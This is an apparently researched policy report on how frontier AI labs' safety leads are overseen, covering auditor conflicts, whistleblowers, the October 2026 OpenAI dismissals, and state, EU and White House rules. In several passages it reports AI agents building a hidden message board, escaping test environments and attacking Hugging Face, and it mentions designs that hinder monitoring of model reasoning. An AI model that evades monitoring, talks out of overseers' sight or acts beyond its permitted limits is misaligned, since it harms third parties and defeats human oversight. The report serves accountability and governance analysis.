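Many people who know enough to audit a frontier lab have worked at one. Brundage, for example, advised OpenAI on policy before founding an institute that promotes AI auditing. METR began as a project of the research centre that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Former employees know where a lab records its decisions and which answers are evasive, but they may also own shares in the lab or have close friends there.

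An evaluator's shares in the lab are the easier problem. If an evaluator owns $2 million of a lab's stock and an honest but harsh report would reduce its value by 5 percent, the evaluator would lose $100,000 by writing it. Kalkar and colleagues endorse barring anyone who owns such shares, or has an immediate relative who does, from the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues would ban only lead auditors from owning shares and let others take part if they disclose their holdings, because a complete ban might leave too few experts. Many labs are also private companies, so former employees often can't sell their shares quickly.

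Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, in either direction. An evaluator who hopes to join a lab next year has much the same reason to please it as an audit firm that hopes for another contract. Where a long wait would exclude too many people, they suggest that a recent lab employee could do one narrow technical task under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

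Shared beliefs are harder to deal with. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators and lab staff belong to the same social circles and think alike about which risks matter, so they may overlook the same things. A register of shareholdings would not reveal this, and Kalkar and colleagues concede that researchers still need to work out how to measure such conflicts. Adding people from other professions would help. For example, an accountant from outside the AI field may be the first to ask why nobody wrote down the safety lead's objection.

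### Who controls what the public learns?

An evaluator can reach an honest conclusion that the public never sees. According to Brundage and colleagues, labs usually negotiate a separate contract for each assessment, with strict confidentiality, and sometimes do not disclose who did the work. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators, and by November Kalkar and colleagues were reporting tensions over what those evaluators could publish. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that researchers who test models without an invitation risk losing their access or facing legal threats.

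Evaluators keep some secrets as well. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover METR's funding and its relationships with labs as well as technical material. METR has good reason for this, since a lab won't share its records with an organisation that leaks. But it means outsiders must rely partly on METR to report its own conflicts of interest. METR promises that its assessments will disclose any it could not resolve. A common standard would make such promises easier to compare. One such standard, AEF-1, already requires AI evaluators to disclose their conflicts, including financial dependence, and prohibits pay that depends on the result.

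Kalkar and colleagues would require a public statement after every evaluation, giving its scope, result and limits. A lab could dispute a finding, but an unresolved dispute would stay on the record. "Insufficient evidence" would count as a valid result, so a lab could not get a clean report by withholding documents. If the rule covered every evaluation a lab commissioned, it would also stop the lab from hiring several auditors and publishing only the most favorable report.

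The proposal also includes a payment system close to the one in Gujarat. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block. Several people who wrote the proposal work for evaluation organisations that might benefit from such a fund, but the Gujarat results support the proposal's main idea.

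The fees would probably have to be compulsory. Meta funded its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million, but the board still relies on Meta to add more money. A voluntary fund for AI audits would have the same weakness, since a lab could stop contributing after a bad report.

A lab can give up some control before a fund exists. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, could choose the auditor, agree on the questions and receive the report before the chief executive does. The company would still pay, but executives who might have overruled the safety lead would no longer choose the auditor who checks whether they did.

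## What do employees reveal that boards and auditors miss?

Employees know about warnings that managers set aside and objections that nobody wrote down. An auditor learns of these only by asking the right question, and a director learns of them only if someone speaks up. Staff often have good reasons to stay quiet, and the dispute in which three of OpenAI's safety researchers lost their jobs in October 2026 may have given their colleagues another reason.

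### Why staff notice first

A safety process usually fails in small steps. For instance, a lab might move up a launch date and cut a two-week test to three days. The researcher who runs the test knows that day, but an auditor may see only the finished report months later, and it will look complete. Staff can also notice omissions, such as a test that the last model went through and this one didn't.

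About two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff noticed the AI agents' messages on a message board the agents had built for themselves. No outside auditor would have thought to ask about such a board. But staff can still misjudge a problem they see early, as OpenAI's did in June when they saw no need to stop the agents.

Research on corporate fraud suggests that employees find things auditors miss. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees revealed 17 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the SEC. Of the employees the study identified by name, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly as a result of exposing the fraud. Fraud is easier to recognise than a weak safety test, so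 employees at an AI lab may be less willing to report what they see.

### What keeps them quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements gave departing staff a strong financial reason to stay silent. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the agreements banned signers from criticizing the company for life and from mentioning the ban. Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to give up about $1.7 million. After the report, OpenAI dropped these terms, released most former employees from them and said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. The threat could still have kept people quiet, since OpenAI had no reason to carry it out against those who complied.

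A few weeks later, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted in full in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*. The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they focus on illegal acts, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. It also said that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight," a line quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

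The letter asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Its most controversial request was that companies not punish staff who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. A lab could reasonably object that this lets any employee decide when the other routes have failed, but if staff had no last resort, a company could ignore every internal report without consequence.

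Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for calling the company reckless without offering many details. The signatories blamed confidentiality agreements, which is a fair explanation, but readers still could not judge whether the accusation was right. An employee's warning is therefore often most useful to someone who can investigate it, such as an auditor or a regulator.

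Employees face obstacles besides money and contracts. Many safety researchers joined a lab because they believe in its mission, and they may fear that a scandal would help a less careful rival. Many are also unsure whether what they saw was a violation. OpenAI's rule to "halt" development of a critically dangerous model allowed some work to continue, so an employee who saw people working on such a model in August could not easily tell whether the company was breaking the rule.

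Employees can reduce their personal risk by speaking out in large numbers. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed a petition to slow frontier development, and a company can hardly fire 394 people at once. But a petition expresses an opinion that many people share, whereas only two or three employees may know that a particular test never took place, so numbers may not protect them.

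### The warnings before the July break-in

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the break-in at Hugging Face. They worried that the company was not monitoring its latest models properly during tests, so it could neither judge how advanced the models were nor make sure they were safe. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company took no extra precautions.

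OpenAI responded to the report by stressing its commitment to safety and saying it acts promptly on problems people raise. That general assurance doesn't show whether anyone acted on these two emails.

The newspaper saw the emails, so this is much better evidence than an anonymous recollection. The weakness described in them was the one that mattered, because OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report on the incident also showed that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments.

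Hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose executives get 40 safety warnings a year, and two of them turn out to describe the cause of a serious accident. Journalists will find those two but not the other 38. Executives who acted on all 40 might never release a model. Judging them fairly would require seeing all 40 warnings, with the reply to each and the reason for it. Still, the reported reply was about the release date, and it would be easier to defend if executives had examined the monitoring and found it good enough.

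In the same investigation, employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. A board that questioned only Altman, who formally has the final say, might not have heard from the people who knew the most.

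Independent researchers also said OpenAI at first brushed them off when they found flaws that exposed employees' internal messages, the company's code and users' conversations with ChatGPT. Staff had raised concerns about security practices since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, five people told Reuters in a story AsiaOne carried as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). These complaints are more about ordinary security than about models' dangerous abilities, but a preparedness function depends on both, because its safeguards do little good if someone can steal the model.

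### The October dismissals

On October 1, 2026, two days after the New York Times report, the Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI told reporters that day that an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). A week later the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. The table combines the letter with each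 researcher's posts on X.

| Researcher | The reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they stood |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared company secrets, removed sensitive details from documents and checked with his managers |
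| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and IT failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

Korbak said OpenAI gave him this reason only verbally, with no details of what he had said or when. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual" and believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also denied leaking a story about Astra to The Information, a technology news site. The article described a new design that might make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. They argued they had no motive, because the article had hurt their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs.

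OpenAI rejected this account. Its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed, according to AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company said it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns, and it praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas. It also agreed with their recommendations to keep models monitorable, bring in outside auditors as promised and protect open discussion with other safety researchers. OpenAI said it was already finalising contracts with outside assessors.

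An employer can have good reasons to say so little. The details could expose the information it was trying to protect, identify colleagues who gave evidence, or hurt its position in a lawsuit. OpenAI also needs to be able to trust its safety researchers, because they see some of its most sensitive material, including methods for misusing its models. Sharing that material could do harm even if the motive were good.

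But OpenAI's statements are not fully consistent. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, found that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct without linking the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) paraphrases OpenAI as telling NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests that their work with the evaluator was at least part of the case against them.

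Both sides could be partly right, since Korbak could have believed he was doing his job while telling METR more than OpenAI allowed. The question is whether OpenAI had a clear rule at the time. The company says the three "violated clear policies", while the three say in their letter that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along. A dated copy of the policy and the messages it supposedly prohibited would probably settle this. It would also help to know whether other employees had shared similar information and kept their jobs.

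None of that evidence was public when the two sides made their statements. METR declined to comment, and the researchers did not answer NPR's interview requests. The researchers also mentioned a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board, and said OpenAI had never raised it with them. The SSC could ask for the investigation file and interview both sides, and the letter gave it good reason to.

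Wang wrote that they were not the first people to leave OpenAI under suspicious circumstances. In a similar earlier dispute, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, lost his job in 2024 after writing a memo about weak security at the company. OpenAI accused him of leaking information. He said he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive, and that this was normal practice. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi cautioned that this was only Aschenbrenner's account. OpenAI later said that his concerns had not led to his dismissal.

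The October dismissals could make other employees more cautious even if OpenAI had excellent grounds, because employees who don't know what the three did can't tell how to avoid being dismissed themselves. Suppose five people notice that a release has skipped a test, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is about 67 percent. If the dismissals lower each person's chance to 5 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to about 23 percent. OpenAI could limit the damage, without discussing the case, by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell outside evaluators.

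### Where can an employee report a problem?

Anthropic's published rules are more specific than OpenAI's about what happens to a report. Anthropic lets employees report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and has a separate policy on noncompliance that prohibits retaliation. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI directs employees to its general Raising Concerns Policy and promises to track and investigate reports of violations of the framework.

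| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a report? | The RSO | The channels in the Raising Concerns Policy, which include an anonymous hotline |
| Can it reach the board? | Yes. The board gets quarterly updates, and at least one director directly receives any report about the RSO | The framework doesn't promise it, but California law requires it for some reports |
| May staff take it to an outside evaluator? | The policy's reporting route leads to the RSO and the board | The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to write clear rules |

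The direct route to a director matters because the RSO helps approve Anthropic's releases. Without that route, an employee who thought the RSO had wrongly approved a model would have to complain to the RSO. The quarterly updates include unsubstantiated reports, so directors can also notice if several people have raised the same worry and managers have dismissed it each time.

The five US senators who asked about OpenAI's compute promise in 2024 also asked about its reporting channels. In a letter from Senator Brian Schatz's office, they noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers, and asked whether it did the same itself and "to whom those channels report". Who receives the reports matters more than whether a hotline exists. If calls about a rushed launch go to the executives who are rushing it, those executives mainly learn who objects.

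Even a good reporting channel to the board can be too slow. If an employee had reported the agents' messages in mid-May, just after a quarterly update, directors might not have heard about them until mid-August, a month after the attack. Under a better rule, a director would receive reports about a test in progress within a day or two, and the quarterly summary would cover everything else.

### What the law protects

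California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some lab employees who disclose certain dangers. Frontier developers can't punish them for doing so or use contracts to stop them. The employees can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Even if they turn out to be wrong, they are protected if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities posed a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

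Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them monthly on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The company does not have to share a report with a director accused in it. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps employees because the company usually has most of the records.

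The biggest gap in SB 53's special protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They don't cover contractors. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but an engineer who maintains the servers might not, even if they were the first to see an agent escape. An older California law protects employees generally when they report suspected legal violations to the government or their managers. The engineer could probably rely on that law to report that a large developer skipped a test required by its published safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

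To qualify under the law, the danger must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who sees sloppy monitoring may not be able to explain how it would lead to harm on that scale. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives could have faced this problem if the company had punished them. The law would not have required executives to take their advice, or to pass an ordinary email on to the board.

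SB 53 also does not list outside evaluators among the people to whom employees may safely report. If Korbak's account is correct, and OpenAI dismissed him for what he told METR, this part of the law might not protect him. He could still argue that the real reason was a concern he had raised inside the company.

A federal bill would fill some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and the Senate referred it to committee. The bill would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. Workers who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and employment contracts could not waive these rights. But the bill protects only reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the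 company, so it would not protect an employee who spoke to METR.

Labs could close that gap themselves. In September, OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators, who would be in daily contact with its staff. OpenAI could write contracts that let any employee speak to the evaluators privately about safety, require the evaluators to keep the employee's name from managers, and bar the company from treating the conversation as a leak.

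## What does the law require, and who enforces it?

No American law yet requires anyone outside a frontier lab to check its preparedness function. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois will require the same from January 1, 2027, and Illinois will add a yearly outside audit in 2028. The European Union has more detailed rules about who in a company must be responsible for severe risks, and it can impose much larger fines. Six companies have promised the White House that they will undergo outside audits, but there is no penalty for breaking that promise.

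None of these rules gives a safety lead a veto. The American laws mostly require a lab to respect whatever powers it chose to give its safety lead, so a lab that granted few powers has few such obligations.

### California: publish a framework and follow it

SB 53 puts its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. According to the law's official digest, they must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework.

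The framework has to describe, among other things, how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of using its models internally. It also has to describe how the company approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The law lets the company choose those practices, and does not require a safety lead or a reporting line from that person to the board. OpenAI's rule that the chief executive decides and Anthropic's rule that two people decide together are both acceptable under the law.

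A large developer must follow the framework it wrote. If its framework requires the safety lead's approval for every release and executives launch a model without that approval, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Nobody else can sue under this part of the law.

Labs can limit which of their commitments are legally binding by choosing which document to use for legal compliance. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements, and Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. California may therefore be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in a lab's main safety policy.

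Vague wording also protects a lab. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework called for. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. Because a lab writes its own framework, it can nearly always find a reading under which it complied. A precise framework is more useful to a safety lead, but it also gives the attorney general more to sue over, so labs have a slight legal incentive to be imprecise.

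A lab can also change its framework, and SB 53 gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons. In principle, a lab could drop the requirement for the safety lead's approval, launch a model the next day and tell the public four weeks later, without breaking the framework in force at launch. It would still have to justify the change in writing, which would be embarrassing.

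California does not require an outside check. According to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's guide, a large developer releasing a new model must disclose its risk assessments and "whether third-party evaluators were involved". A lab can answer that none were. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents the law as a way to start with "structured transparency" and gather evidence for later regulation. That is a reasonable first step while standards for auditing a frontier lab are new, but the evidence is mostly about models and includes little about whose view prevailed when people disagreed over one.

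The state receives some information that the public doesn't. Large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They may redact what they publish, but must keep the unredacted versions for five years. An investigator who later suspects that executives hid a safety lead's objection could at least look for it there.

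SB 53's ban on misleading statements may prove more useful than its rules on frameworks. A large developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. For example, if Birch, the weaker of the two hypothetical labs, boasted that it followed its safety lead's advice in most reviews, a court might well find that misleading.

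The fines are too small to deter a large company by themselves. Suppose a lab could earn $50 million by skipping a month of safety work that its framework requires. Even if the attorney general were certain to find out and win the full $1 million, the lab would still be $49 million better off. Customers, investors and staff might punish the lab more severely, but only if they heard about the breach, and the law doesn't assign anyone to look for breaches.

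### New York: the same duties and a new regulator

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further than this. It would have banned a large developer from deploying a model if that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A lab could have followed its own framework and still broken the law, so a safety lead could have told executives that a launch might be illegal even if the framework allowed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the rewrite removed the ban.

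The three state laws now have "nearly identical definitions, requirements, and enforcement mechanisms", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Under the amended RAISE Act, large developers must publish and follow a framework. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

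New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so the office's staff may know from experience how a company can sideline a chief risk officer. But the act does not require the office to conduct audits, and a small office could easily spend its first year reading documents that the labs chose to send.

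### Illinois: the first compulsory audit

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) summarises the act as requiring large developers "to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance annually". The audit requirement covers developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and begins on January 1, 2028. The act also has rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*.

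This is a big improvement on California's law because someone will look for breaches every year, even if no one has complained. Publication also makes it harder for a lab to hide an audit it has commissioned.

But the law requires an audit of compliance, which doesn't necessarily show the public whether the safety lead has any power. Birch would pass the audit even though its executives rejected all three of the lead's recommendations to delay, because its framework lets them. The auditor might find a problem with the four releases that executives exempted from review by calling them minor, but only if the framework defined "major" clearly enough that calling them minor could violate it.

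The fines are also low compared with the cost of an audit. A summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more. A lab might therefore save money by not hiring an auditor in the first year. It probably wouldn't try, because the refusal would be public and the second fine would be larger, but it might still look for the cheapest audit that satisfied the law.

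Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act, so a customer or a dismissed employee cannot sue under it. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a state agency must identify federal laws, regulations or guidance documents with substantially equivalent or stricter requirements, including on audits, and labs could satisfy the Illinois act by complying with those. This would spare labs from paying for the same audit twice. But if the state accepted weak federal guidance as equivalent, its law would lose its main difference from California's.

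According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed the three states' common approach as the basis for a national standard, an idea it calls "reverse federalism". A lab that has to meet one state's rules will often find it simplest to meet them everywhere. Illinois's rules could therefore lead to outside audits of labs that have no offices there.

### The European Union: who must own the risk?

The EU has the rules that most directly affect a safety lead's power. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" (risks large enough to affect society as a whole) from their most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing the Code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the regulator that it meets the act's requirements in some other way.

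The eighth commitment of the Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the company. The Code divides this work into four jobs and describes an arrangement that is presumed to be adequate.

| Job | What the person or group does | Who does it in the Code's model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervises how the company assesses and reduces the risks | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
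| Ownership | Manages the risks and responds to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Helps with risk assessment and checks how it is going | An executive who does not also run research or product development |
| Assurance | Tells the board or independent body whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar person, with outside help where appropriate |

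This closely follows the three lines model. Most of a preparedness function's work falls under support and monitoring, so under the Code's model arrangement, someone like the safety lead would be one of the company's top executives, with no responsibility for research or product launches. Someone else would check the safety lead's work and report on it to the board.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic obviously fits this arrangement. OpenAI reportedly put one executive in charge of both research and safety in July 2026. If that executive also monitors systemic risk, OpenAI has combined roles that the Code is meant to keep separate. If Saachi Jain does the monitoring, she may not rank high enough to count as an executive. Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would be its Responsible Scaling Officer. If he still holds both posts, the person who must approve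 a release also helps lead the research behind it. Neither company would necessarily be in breach, because the Code lets signatories adapt the four jobs to their own structure, but each would have to explain why its version works as well.

The Code also requires a signatory's top management to oversee whether the people with these jobs get what they need, including staff, money, information and computing power. This covers two of the six signs of a safety lead's authority, and no American state law has an equivalent. If a preparedness team complained that executives kept refusing it compute, as OpenAI's Superalignment researchers did, the regulator could ask for the allocation records. But the resources only have to be "appropriate" for the risk, and the Code sets no minimum. The regulator would have to argue that a particular budget was too small, probably against a company that knows much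 more about what its tests cost.

The same commitment covers what the Code calls a "healthy risk culture". Staff who assess risks should be independent enough to do so without bias, and should be able to challenge decisions. An inspector would find this harder to check than a budget, but the provision would be relevant if a lab repeatedly pushed its safety lead to withdraw objections before they were recorded.

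Even so, the Code does not specify whose view prevails. In the disagreement over the pathogen, the head of research would be responsible for the risk, the safety lead would recommend a three-month delay, and the board committee would supervise both, but the chief executive could still approve the launch. The Code makes it more likely that directors would hear about the disagreement and that somebody other than the chief executive would have to defend the decision.

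Signatories to the Code must write a safety framework, put it into practice and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. At least once a year, they must check whether they have followed the framework and record any lapses. They must have outside evaluators test many of their models, but the Code calls for outside assurance of governance only "as appropriate". A lab could therefore satisfy the Code without letting an outsider read its release decisions.

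OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the commitment on responsibility. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

The AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their developers until August 2, 2026. During the first year, it planned to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

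The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum penalty for one breach of a framework. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and, in serious cases, restrict the model or order it off the European market. Such an order would cost a lab more than almost any fine, and the risk of one would give a safety lead a much stronger argument in discussions about a launch date.

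The act applies to models that companies place on the EU market, so it may not cover models that a lab is still testing in California, like those that attacked Hugging Face. California's law covers the internal use of models more clearly.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.) Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. The accord is two pages long, and one of those pages is for signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

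The accord describes four layers of oversight. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. An internal team should check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure problems get fixed.

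In principle, this would fill the gap that Schuett found above the preparedness team. Mascellino treats the internal team as a kind of internal auditor that reports to the board committee, as the outside auditor does. A safety lead's warning could then reach the directors by at least two routes that bypass the chief executive.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the administration's AI task force met with the companies. Stan (2026) lists their commitments in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

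The December wording is looser than the accord's about the internal team's job. In September, that job was to check whether the controls worked. In December, the White House said the companies would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", as quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Every large lab already has people who monitor model safety, so a company could rename its preparedness team, announce that it had met the deadline, and still have nobody checking that team's work.

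As Stan points out, the agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract on December 31 and hold its board meeting four weeks later, before the auditor had found anything. The directors would then review plans and the company's own account of itself. An audit at AAL-2 takes months, so a January deadline would have been unrealistic, but the agreement could easily have set one for the summer of 2027.

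The agreement also does not define who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is right. Under the agreement, each lab also chooses and pays its own auditor.

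The accord also sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If a company missed the December deadline, the task force could criticize it publicly or stop inviting it to meetings. The government also buys AI and controls some exports, so displeasing it could cost a company money, but no rule connects those powers to the accord.

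Existing laws are a more promising way to enforce the accord. If a lab wrote its promise of an annual audit into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could fine it for skipping the audit. If it told customers that independent auditors had checked its safeguards when they hadn't, a state could sue it for deception. The accord would then matter mainly because it got the companies to make specific public statements.

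Congress has not made any of this compulsory. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, but Trump opposes federal legislation. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House AI task force, and that consensus was elusive.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it over the attack on Hugging Face. The suit is the first big test of whether a state can hold a frontier lab accountable after its safety process has failed. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

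The suit relies on two laws much older and broader than SB 53. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares, and cities and states have used it against polluters and, more recently, opioid companies. Under these laws, the state doesn't have to show that OpenAI broke its own framework, so vague wording in the framework is less of a defence.

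SB 53 also might not have covered the attack itself. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report it.

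The complaint's most striking allegation is that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of AI agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. There may be an innocent explanation. For example, the state may have used a broader definition of "incident" in its questions than OpenAI used in its reports. But investigators with a subpoena learned of at least 53 incidents that OpenAI had not made public, which shows how much more a state can find out than a reader of a lab's publications.

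According to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out" the company over a problem that every major lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. Anthropic and Meta have reported models that went beyond their test environments, so OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is fair. It is weaker as a defence, because if every lab knew that agents could escape, OpenAI had more reason to watch its own closely.

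*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The two employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring months before the attack could be important witnesses on that question. If OpenAI answers that their warning seems important only in hindsight, a court, unlike a newspaper, can order it to produce the other warnings it received and its replies to them.

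This power to compel evidence is the lawsuit's greatest advantage over every earlier check on OpenAI. The state's lawyers can question OpenAI's staff under oath about decisions that METR's investigation left out, such as who chose to resume the tests in July and whether the Head of Preparedness knew. A trial could teach the public more about a safety lead's real authority than any framework or audit has so far, but much of the evidence may stay private if OpenAI settles, as companies usually do.

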